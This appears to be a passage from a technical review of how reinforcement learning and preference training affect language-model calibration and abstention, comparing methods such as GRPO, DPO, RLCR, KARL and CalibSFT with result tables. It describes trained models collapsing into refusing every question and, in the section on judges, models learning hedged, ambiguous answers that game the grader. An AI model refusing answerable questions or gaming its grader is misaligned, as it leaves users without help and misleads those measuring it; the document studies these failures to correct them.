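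RLCR uses the same reward with α = 1, apart from a constant. Che and colleagues recommend a value above 1, because at α = 1 the model has no incentive to improve on questions it has no chance of answering correctly. With the value they used, α = 2, a small gain in accuracy on a question the model has a 10% chance of getting right adds 1.2 points of reward per unit of probability, compared with 0.2 under RLCR.

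With this reward, the 1.5B model's confidence cleared the threshold on about 80% of answerable questions, up from 47%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7B model's confidence ended up above the threshold on 98% of answerable questions, with 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. For both models, a small trained layer read the confidence from the model's internal state before the model answered. The RLCR results make it plausible that confidence the model writes out would work as well, but this remains an open question.

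### Why a penalty of 1 often works

Several groups have trained useful models with abstention credit, usually with λ = 1. At that value, GRPO's distortion disappears because the penalty it substitutes equals the one the developer chose. Answering everything is also less likely to lose points with the 50% threshold.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward on NaturalQuestions, a collection of real search queries, without retrieved documents, and compared it with the paper's own method, also called KARL. In both studies, a language model with access to reference answers judged correctness.

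| Model and test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, CRAG with retrieved pages | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| | +1/0/−1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without retrieval | None | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| | +1/0/−1 | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | +1/0/−1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
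| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| | +1/0/−1 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

The fixed reward cut errors sharply everywhere, but it worked best where the model knew more. With retrieved pages, a Llama model trained always to answer got 51% of CRAG questions right, so the rewards and penalties for answering everything roughly cancelled out. On NaturalQuestions, untrained Qwen answered only 23% correctly, and training with the fixed reward halved that share. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on NaturalQuestions with a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question.

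These results fit Che and colleagues' first condition, but that condition alone doesn't predict collapse. Qwen got fewer than a third of CRAG questions right without retrieval, yet after training it still answered a third of them and was usually correct when it did. Likewise, in Che and colleagues' simulations with an average accuracy of 55%, answering everything lost points once the penalty λ exceeded about 1.2, but models kept refusing every question only when λ was about 4 or higher.

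A strict verifier can make a model abstain too often, as a harsh penalty can. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a rule-based one, the trained model gave almost no correct answers, made errors on 3.6% of questions and abstained on the rest. Rule-based checks often reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, so answering would have earned less reward than it should have.

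### Adjusting the credit to the question

KARL changes the reward according to the eight responses sampled for each question. Abstaining is penalized as much as an error if at least one response is correct, and earns +1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use an ordinary 1-or-0 reward, so that the model learns to answer before refusing becomes its usual response. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward.

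This also lowers the threshold. If the other seven responses all attempt an answer, abstaining earns more than answering only when (1 − p)⁷ > p, which means p is below about 20%. This calculation is not in the paper, and it ignores GRPO's normalization. Part of KARL's advantage in accuracy over the fixed reward may therefore come from favoring answers at a lower chance of being right, which would also explain KARL's higher error rate. The threshold rises as the other responses abstain more, so abstention can still lead to more abstention. Without the first stage, Llama abstained on 50% of NaturalQuestions and got 36.0% right.

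*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the +1/0/−1 reward but adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of abstentions after GRPO's normalization, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. This encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones, with the threshold still at 50% correct. Adding the same term to the reward instead lowered accuracy by 0.76 points, because it changed the group's mean and so weakened the signal from rare correct answers.

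TIAR's benefit over the fixed reward was small. It had a better abstention score on 17 of 31 datasets, close to an even split, and accuracy was nearly identical at 72.6% and 72.7%. These figures come from one training run per method. Reducing the adjustment to 0.3 of full strength made both measures much worse, so the method may be sensitive to its settings.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind LoVeC, trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent with a method called AWA-RL. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the credit for abstaining equals the chance of being right above which the model should answer. With a credit of 0.05, a rational agent should answer whenever that chance is more than 5%. AWA-RL instead sets the credit to 1 − p^γ, where p is an earlier estimate of the model's chance of answering that question correctly and γ is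 a setting. It then lowers the credit if the model refuses more often than expected.

| Starting point | Credit for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervised phase | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Supervised phase first | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
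| | 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| | AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

Without a supervised phase, even the tiny fixed credit led the agent to refuse every question. The agent probably succeeded too rarely at first for answering to earn more reward than refusing, and refusing is much easier to learn than a search over several steps. After supervised training on 5,000 example searches, fixed credits no longer caused this collapse. At similar refusal rates of about 23%, the agent trained with the adaptive credit was 2.1 points more accurate than the one trained with a fixed credit of 0.2. The adaptive credit's larger benefit is making training possible from a weak starting point.

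### Refusals and reward models

In preference training, abstention credit has one advantage over a scoring rule, because it needs only the relative scores that a reward model gives to responses to one prompt. Suppose a reward model gives an average score of C to correct answers, W to wrong answers and A to refusals. Answering then earns more when

p > (A − W) / (C − W).

The table applies this formula, which is not from a published paper, to some invented scores.

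| Reward model | Correct | Wrong | Refusal | Threshold for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral toward refusals | 2 | −2 | 0 | 50% |
| Favors refusals | 2 | −2 | 1 | 75% |
| Mildly dislikes refusals | 2 | −2 | −1 | 25% |
| Scores refusals like errors | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0% |
| Misses most errors | 2 | 1 | 0 | Never abstains |

Fein and colleagues found a penalty on hedging, which suggests that the confidence thresholds for answering are too low. The size of the penalty for outright refusals is unknown, however. A reward model that overlooks factual errors makes guessing even more attractive.

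The more likely failure in preference training is therefore a model that never abstains. The factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) also approaches zero when the model almost always answers, because training then has almost no refusals to reinforce. Gao and colleagues saw this in a verifiable-reward experiment. Their model stopped abstaining after a first stage that used only the 1-or-0 reward, and a second stage that rewarded abstention still left it with no refusals and 44.5% wrong answers. A KL anchor wouldn't help much here, since it pulls the model toward a starting point that already answers nearly everything.

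One remedy is to train the reward model to value refusals. Xu and colleagues took this approach in *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), with a method called reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). It estimates what the model knows from its own sampled answers, then builds preferences that favor refusing over answering wrongly on questions beyond that knowledge. Wei and colleagues compared RLKF with several alternatives on Llama3.1-8B. These are averages over four question sets with retrieved documents:

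| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| RLKF | 37.0% | 35.4% | 27.6% |
| DPO with refusal pairs | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| Repeated DPO, third round | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Repeated DPO, fourth round | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| GRPO with +1/0/−1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Ordinary RLHF barely changed how often the model abstained. RLKF more than tripled the abstention rate and cut errors by about a third with almost no loss of accuracy, so credit for abstaining carries over to preference-based methods. GRPO with a verifiable reward was more accurate and made fewer errors.

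Gao and colleagues tested a DPO version of RLKF trained on NaturalQuestions, and it transferred poorly. Llama's error rate fell from 55.3% to 40.6% on that dataset but rose from 18.0% to 39.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

The DPO rows are weaker evidence about DPO than they appear, because of how the training pairs were built. Wei and colleagues preferred "I don't know" over a wrong answer only when none of 256 sampled responses was correct. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time would meet that test only about 8% of the time. The DPO data therefore trained the model to refuse only questions it almost never got right, while the GRPO reward favored refusal whenever the chance of a correct answer was below 50%. For the other questions, the pairs compared correct answers with wrong ones, so nothing taught the model to prefer a correct answer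 to a refusal. Pan and colleagues used similar refusal pairs, but on one dataset their DPO model made the opposite error and refused too often. Its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with at least 87% for the other methods.

### A threshold for preference pairs

Better pairs could give DPO an adjustable threshold. Suppose that a correct answer beats a refusal, a refusal beats a wrong answer, and the second kind of pair counts λ times as much in the loss. If answering and refusing are the only two choices, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the model's starting odds of answering by

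[p / (λ(1 − p))]^(1/β),

where β is DPO's scaling coefficient. This factor is above 1 exactly when p is above λ/(1 + λ), so the rule of Kalai and colleagues carries over in principle. The calculation is not from a published paper.

DPO would also avoid the vanishing gradient. It learns from fixed pairs, so a pair that ranks a correct answer above a refusal still pushes the model toward answering, even if the model would almost never answer. The gradient levels off at βp instead of falling to zero. But the result still depends on the starting odds, and questions that share an internal signal could interfere with one another.

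### Judges that reward ambiguity

Using a language model to judge free-form answers creates another way around the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that when the judge sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstaining, training encouraged ambiguous ones. "It may be Paris, but I don't know" could count as correct if Paris was right and as an abstention if it wasn't. With a 30% chance of being right and λ = 1, a plain answer scores −0.4 on average, a refusal scores 0, and the ambiguous response scores 0.3. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the ambiguous response is never counted as wrong. Gao and colleagues solved this by using string matching to count any response with a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention, and sending only the rest to the judge.

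Che and colleagues limit their claims about the repair to answers that a program can grade, because a judge that gives credit for hedged text would distort the scoring rule. They did not train the mandatory confidence report with a reward model. The successful GRPO experiments all relied on reference answers too, even when a language model judged the responses. None of these studies tested DPO with the weighted pairs described above, or abstention credit on open-ended requests without reference answers.

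## What happens when one kind of training follows the other?

Developers often use preference training and RLVR one after the other. Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama-3.1-8B, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. In this order, a fix applied during RLVR has to work on a model that earlier stages may already have made overconfident, and the effect of a fix applied during preference training has to last through RLVR. Most tests of fixes, including those of PPO-M and RLCR, measured calibration right after the fix, so they don't show whether the benefit persists through later training.

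### Confident errors increased at every stage of Tülu 3

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tracked token confidence across the saved versions of Tülu 3. They asked each version 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers people, places and works from famous to obscure. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and called an answer confident if this was at least 0.95.

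| Version | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any later training | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The last column, calculated from their figures, separates overconfidence from a general rise in confidence. A calibrated model should get no more than 5% of its answers at this confidence level wrong, and the original model met that standard. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each raised the share of wrong answers by about four percentage points, and RLVR raised it by about two. Most of the overconfidence that a fix during RLVR would need to correct was therefore there before RLVR began.

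Each stage used different data, so these figures don't show which method does more harm in itself, or what would happen if RLVR came before DPO. Huang and colleagues also don't report ECE for each stage.

In their second sequence, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, confident errors rose from 13 after supervised fine-tuning to 655 after DPO. This result is harder to interpret because the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, which can be worded in many ways and so have a lower average token probability. With a threshold of 0.80, the fine-tuned model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the 1,341 of the original Mistral-7B.

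Huang and colleagues also compared five original models with their instruction-tuned versions, which made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors. They attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their own control shows that the prompt format also explains much of it. The original Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors. The instruction-tuned version made 637 with its chat format and 108 with a bare question-and-answer format, so the chat format accounts for about 85% of the increase. It accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in Qwen3-8B and half in Mistral-7B.

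Huang and colleagues limit the damage from DPO by capping the margin by which the model can favor the chosen response. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as this margin widens, so training keeps pushing it wider. With the cap, which needs no answer key, a preference pair stops affecting the model once its margin reaches a limit, and that limit is lower where the starting model was less certain. After eight passes through the preference data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. After one pass, the gap was small, with 1,591 errors with the cap and 1,630 without it. Calibration still got worse with the cap, as ECE rose from 0.28 after one pass to 0.36 after ten. They did not follow the capped DPO with RLVR.

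### Supervised training, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps each on the same 35,000 examples, one with supervised training, one with GRPO and one with DPO. By their account, Qwen3's developers had already used GRPO as the last stage of its training, so each run shows the effect of one more stage on a model that has been through reinforcement learning.

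They measured token confidence. On four multiple-choice and classification tasks, this was the probability of the chosen option relative to the other options. On GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, the model answered and was then asked whether its answer was correct, and its confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". These are averages over the seven tasks:

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
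|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

GRPO and DPO both left confidence sharply concentrated. Xie and colleagues sorted each task's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. On CommonsenseQA, average confidence rounded to 100% in nine of the ten groups under both methods, but accuracy in those groups ranged from 54% to 98% after GRPO and from 62% to 98% after DPO. After supervised training, average confidence ranged from 46% in the lowest group to nearly 100% in the highest and roughly matched each group's accuracy. The small drops in ECE under GRPO and DPO came largely from higher accuracy.

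On TriviaQA without retrieved documents, the sharpening produced underconfidence as well as overconfidence. After GRPO, the model had 1% confidence in a group of answers of which 44% were correct, and 100% confidence in a group of which 79% were correct. This jump comes from the reward for judging its own answers, which is 1 for a correct "Yes" or "No" and 0 otherwise. Like the PPO-M loss, this reward favors "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, whatever the exact probability. Supervised training on the same labels uses log loss, a proper scoring rule, which is lowest when the model's confidence matches the probability that the answer is correct.

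Xie and colleagues call their fix supervised training with self-distillation because the model learns from its own correct solutions to the math and trivia questions. Training on these solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on GSM8K's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%. Correct solutions alone could not have taught the model when its answers were likely to be wrong. The training data also included the right labels for the multiple-choice questions, and "Yes" or "No" labels for a mixture of the model's right and wrong answers. The fix therefore needs known correct answers, as RLCR does.

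The improvement helps a developer who wants the model to look up a question only when its confidence falls below a threshold. With the original model, raising that threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of TriviaQA questions looked up from 25% to only 31%. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so the developer could choose how much retrieval to use.

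The DPO run provides limited evidence about preference training because no one judged which of two responses was better. The chosen responses were the supervised training labels, and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or, for the math and trivia questions, empty strings. Pairs with an empty string teach the model that answering is better than not answering, but not which answer is better. The drop in AUROC also came almost entirely from GSM8K, where it fell from 0.77 to 0.63. The average over the other six tasks was 0.81 both before and after DPO.

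Supervised training doesn't always improve calibration, either. In Tülu 3, supervised training increased the share of confident answers that were wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's stated confidence was still much too high after supervised training on factuality scores, while DPO with the same kind of scores reduced the overconfidence. Xie and colleagues tested their models only on the tasks they had trained them on, so the models' low ECE may not extend to other tasks.

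### Reinforcement learning changes when confidence is informative

A model's confidence can be a poor guide before it reasons and a good one afterward. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), a different group from those behind *ConfTuner* and *Confidence Before Answering*, tested this in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They call it a three-stage analysis, but the stages are before, during and after the model's reasoning, not stages of training. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems in three ways:

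- supervised training on a stronger model's correct solutions
- GRPO with a 1-or-0 reward
- on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's token probabilities on them

The token-confidence score measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are. Because the score is not a probability, it can show whether answers with higher confidence are more likely to be correct, but not whether the confidence level matches how often the answers are correct.

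| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy: vote of all responses | Accuracy: vote of the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The AUROC column shows how well confidence before reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. The GRPO model's 0.32 is well below chance, so the model tended to be more confident about the problems it failed. After reasoning, though, its confidence was more useful than any other model's. Counting only its most confident responses in the vote raised accuracy by 5.4 points, but doing the same for the other two trained models lowered theirs.

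This can be true even though Ma and colleagues found that GRPO lowered the AUROC of token confidence. The vote compares responses to the same problem, while AUROC over a whole test also compares answers to easy and hard problems, and a model can get better at the first and worse at the second. The results suggest that the model's confidence after answering may be a better starting point for a fix that follows RLVR than its confidence before. The study had no preference-trained copy, so it can't show whether preference training has a similar effect.

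### Why a narrow range of stated confidence is hard to correct

Earlier training can also limit what a scoring-rule reward can teach. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, three finished models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, stated their confidence on math problems before any calibration training. All three mostly gave a few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%.

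The researchers prove that the average push from reinforcement learning toward a given confidence value is

π × (u − ū),

where π is the probability that the model states that value, u is the value's expected reward, and ū is the average expected reward over all the values the model might state. If π is close to zero, so is the push, however good the value would be.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct and the model states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. Under the Brier score, stating 30% earns 0.42 more reward on average. If the model states each value half the time, training pushes it toward 30% with a strength of 0.106. If it states 30% only once in a hundred responses, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker. At that rate, a group of eight confidence reports has an 8% chance of including 30% at all.

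Qwen3-8B's confidence still fell in a narrow range after the researchers trained it with RLCR. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a harder test, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. RLCR still reduced ECE from 0.34 to 0.14 and raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82, averaged over eight math tests.

### CalibSFT widens the range first

The proposed fix, CalibSFT, is a short supervised phase before reinforcement learning with a calibration reward:

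1. The model gives 50 responses to each training question, and a program checks them.
2. Each response gets a new confidence, which is the average of its own result (1 or 0) and the share of the 50 responses that were correct. If 60% were correct, a correct response gets 80% and a wrong one gets 30%.
3. The researchers select the same number of responses for each confidence value. Without this step, 61% of the values would be 0% or 100%.
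4. The model learns the new confidence values from all the selected responses, but learns the reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

They tested CalibSFT with RLCR, DCPO, CoCA (from *Confidence Before Answering*), C3RL (from *Scaling with Confidence*) and ReDoubt, which first trains the model to answer correctly and then trains its confidence with a logarithmic score. All the runs in the table trained Qwen3-8B on math. Each cell gives the result without CalibSFT, then with it.

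| Method | ECE, eight math tests | AUROC, eight math tests | ECE, eight other tests | AUROC, eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

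Both measures improved for every method, and average accuracy rose by one to two points. The gains for RLCR and DCPO held across three random seeds.

CalibSFT does not work well on its own. It lowered AUROC on the tests outside mathematics from 0.66 to 0.61. On GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time, it raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.31. At that accuracy, so large an error must come from underconfidence, probably because the balanced examples taught the model to state low confidence as often as high. After RLCR, ECE on GSM8K returned to 0.03. The supervised phase teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale, and the scoring rule then teaches it when to use each part.

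The extra phase also takes more computation than its training time suggests. Fine-tuning takes about 7% of the computing time of an RLCR run, but collecting 50 responses per question took 147 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for RLCR. Developers can reuse those responses with other methods. The runs without CalibSFT were not given extra computation to match, so part of the improvement may come from more training rather than a wider range.

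The researchers measured only finished models, not the versions saved between stages, and they do not trace the narrow range to preference training. Preference training is a plausible cause, given the high ratings that Leng and colleagues found after PPO and DPO. Another possible cause, suggested in work cited by *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that models imitate the way people express uncertainty, which they could learn before any preference training. Measuring stated confidence in each saved version of Tülu 3 would help separate these explanations.

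### Does calibration survive the next stage?

None of these studies calibrated a model and then trained it further without a calibration reward. The closest evidence comes from CalibSFT, which gave a model a wider range of confidence values that lasted through reinforcement learning. On the tests outside mathematics, the three most common values made up 66% of responses after RLCR alone and 10% after CalibSFT followed by RLCR. But RLCR rewards accurate confidence throughout, which may have helped preserve the effect of CalibSFT. In the same study, a model trained with an answer-only reward became badly overconfident, but it had not gone through CalibSFT first. Finlay and colleagues train CALIBER in two stages, but the second stage keeps the calibration rewards when it adds a reward for correct answers, so it doesn't test whether calibration lasts without them either.

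In theory, answer-only RLVR should do little direct harm to confidence that a model states after its answer, because the reward ignores that confidence and the average push on it is therefore zero. This argument is not from a published paper, and there are three ways the calibration could still deteriorate:

- Each update reinforces whatever confidence happened to accompany a correct answer, so the range could narrow by chance.
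- The same weights produce the answer and the confidence, so changes meant for one affect the other.
- The model's accuracy changes during training, which makes its earlier confidence levels out of date.

Ordinary preference training threatens calibration more directly, because a reward model that favors high confidence ratings would push a calibrated model back toward overconfidence unless the developer hid those ratings from the reward model.

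The simplest way to avoid both problems is to calibrate last, as Xie and colleagues did with their supervised phase. But that final phase could undo what preference training achieved. They measured accuracy and confidence on their seven tasks, but not helpfulness in open conversation or refusal of harmful requests.

Developers' public reports offer little help with this question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites 2024 work by OpenAI among the evidence that later training damages the calibration of token probabilities. But the more recent reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed give no calibration figures, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a finished model is calibrated, let alone how each stage of training affected its calibration.
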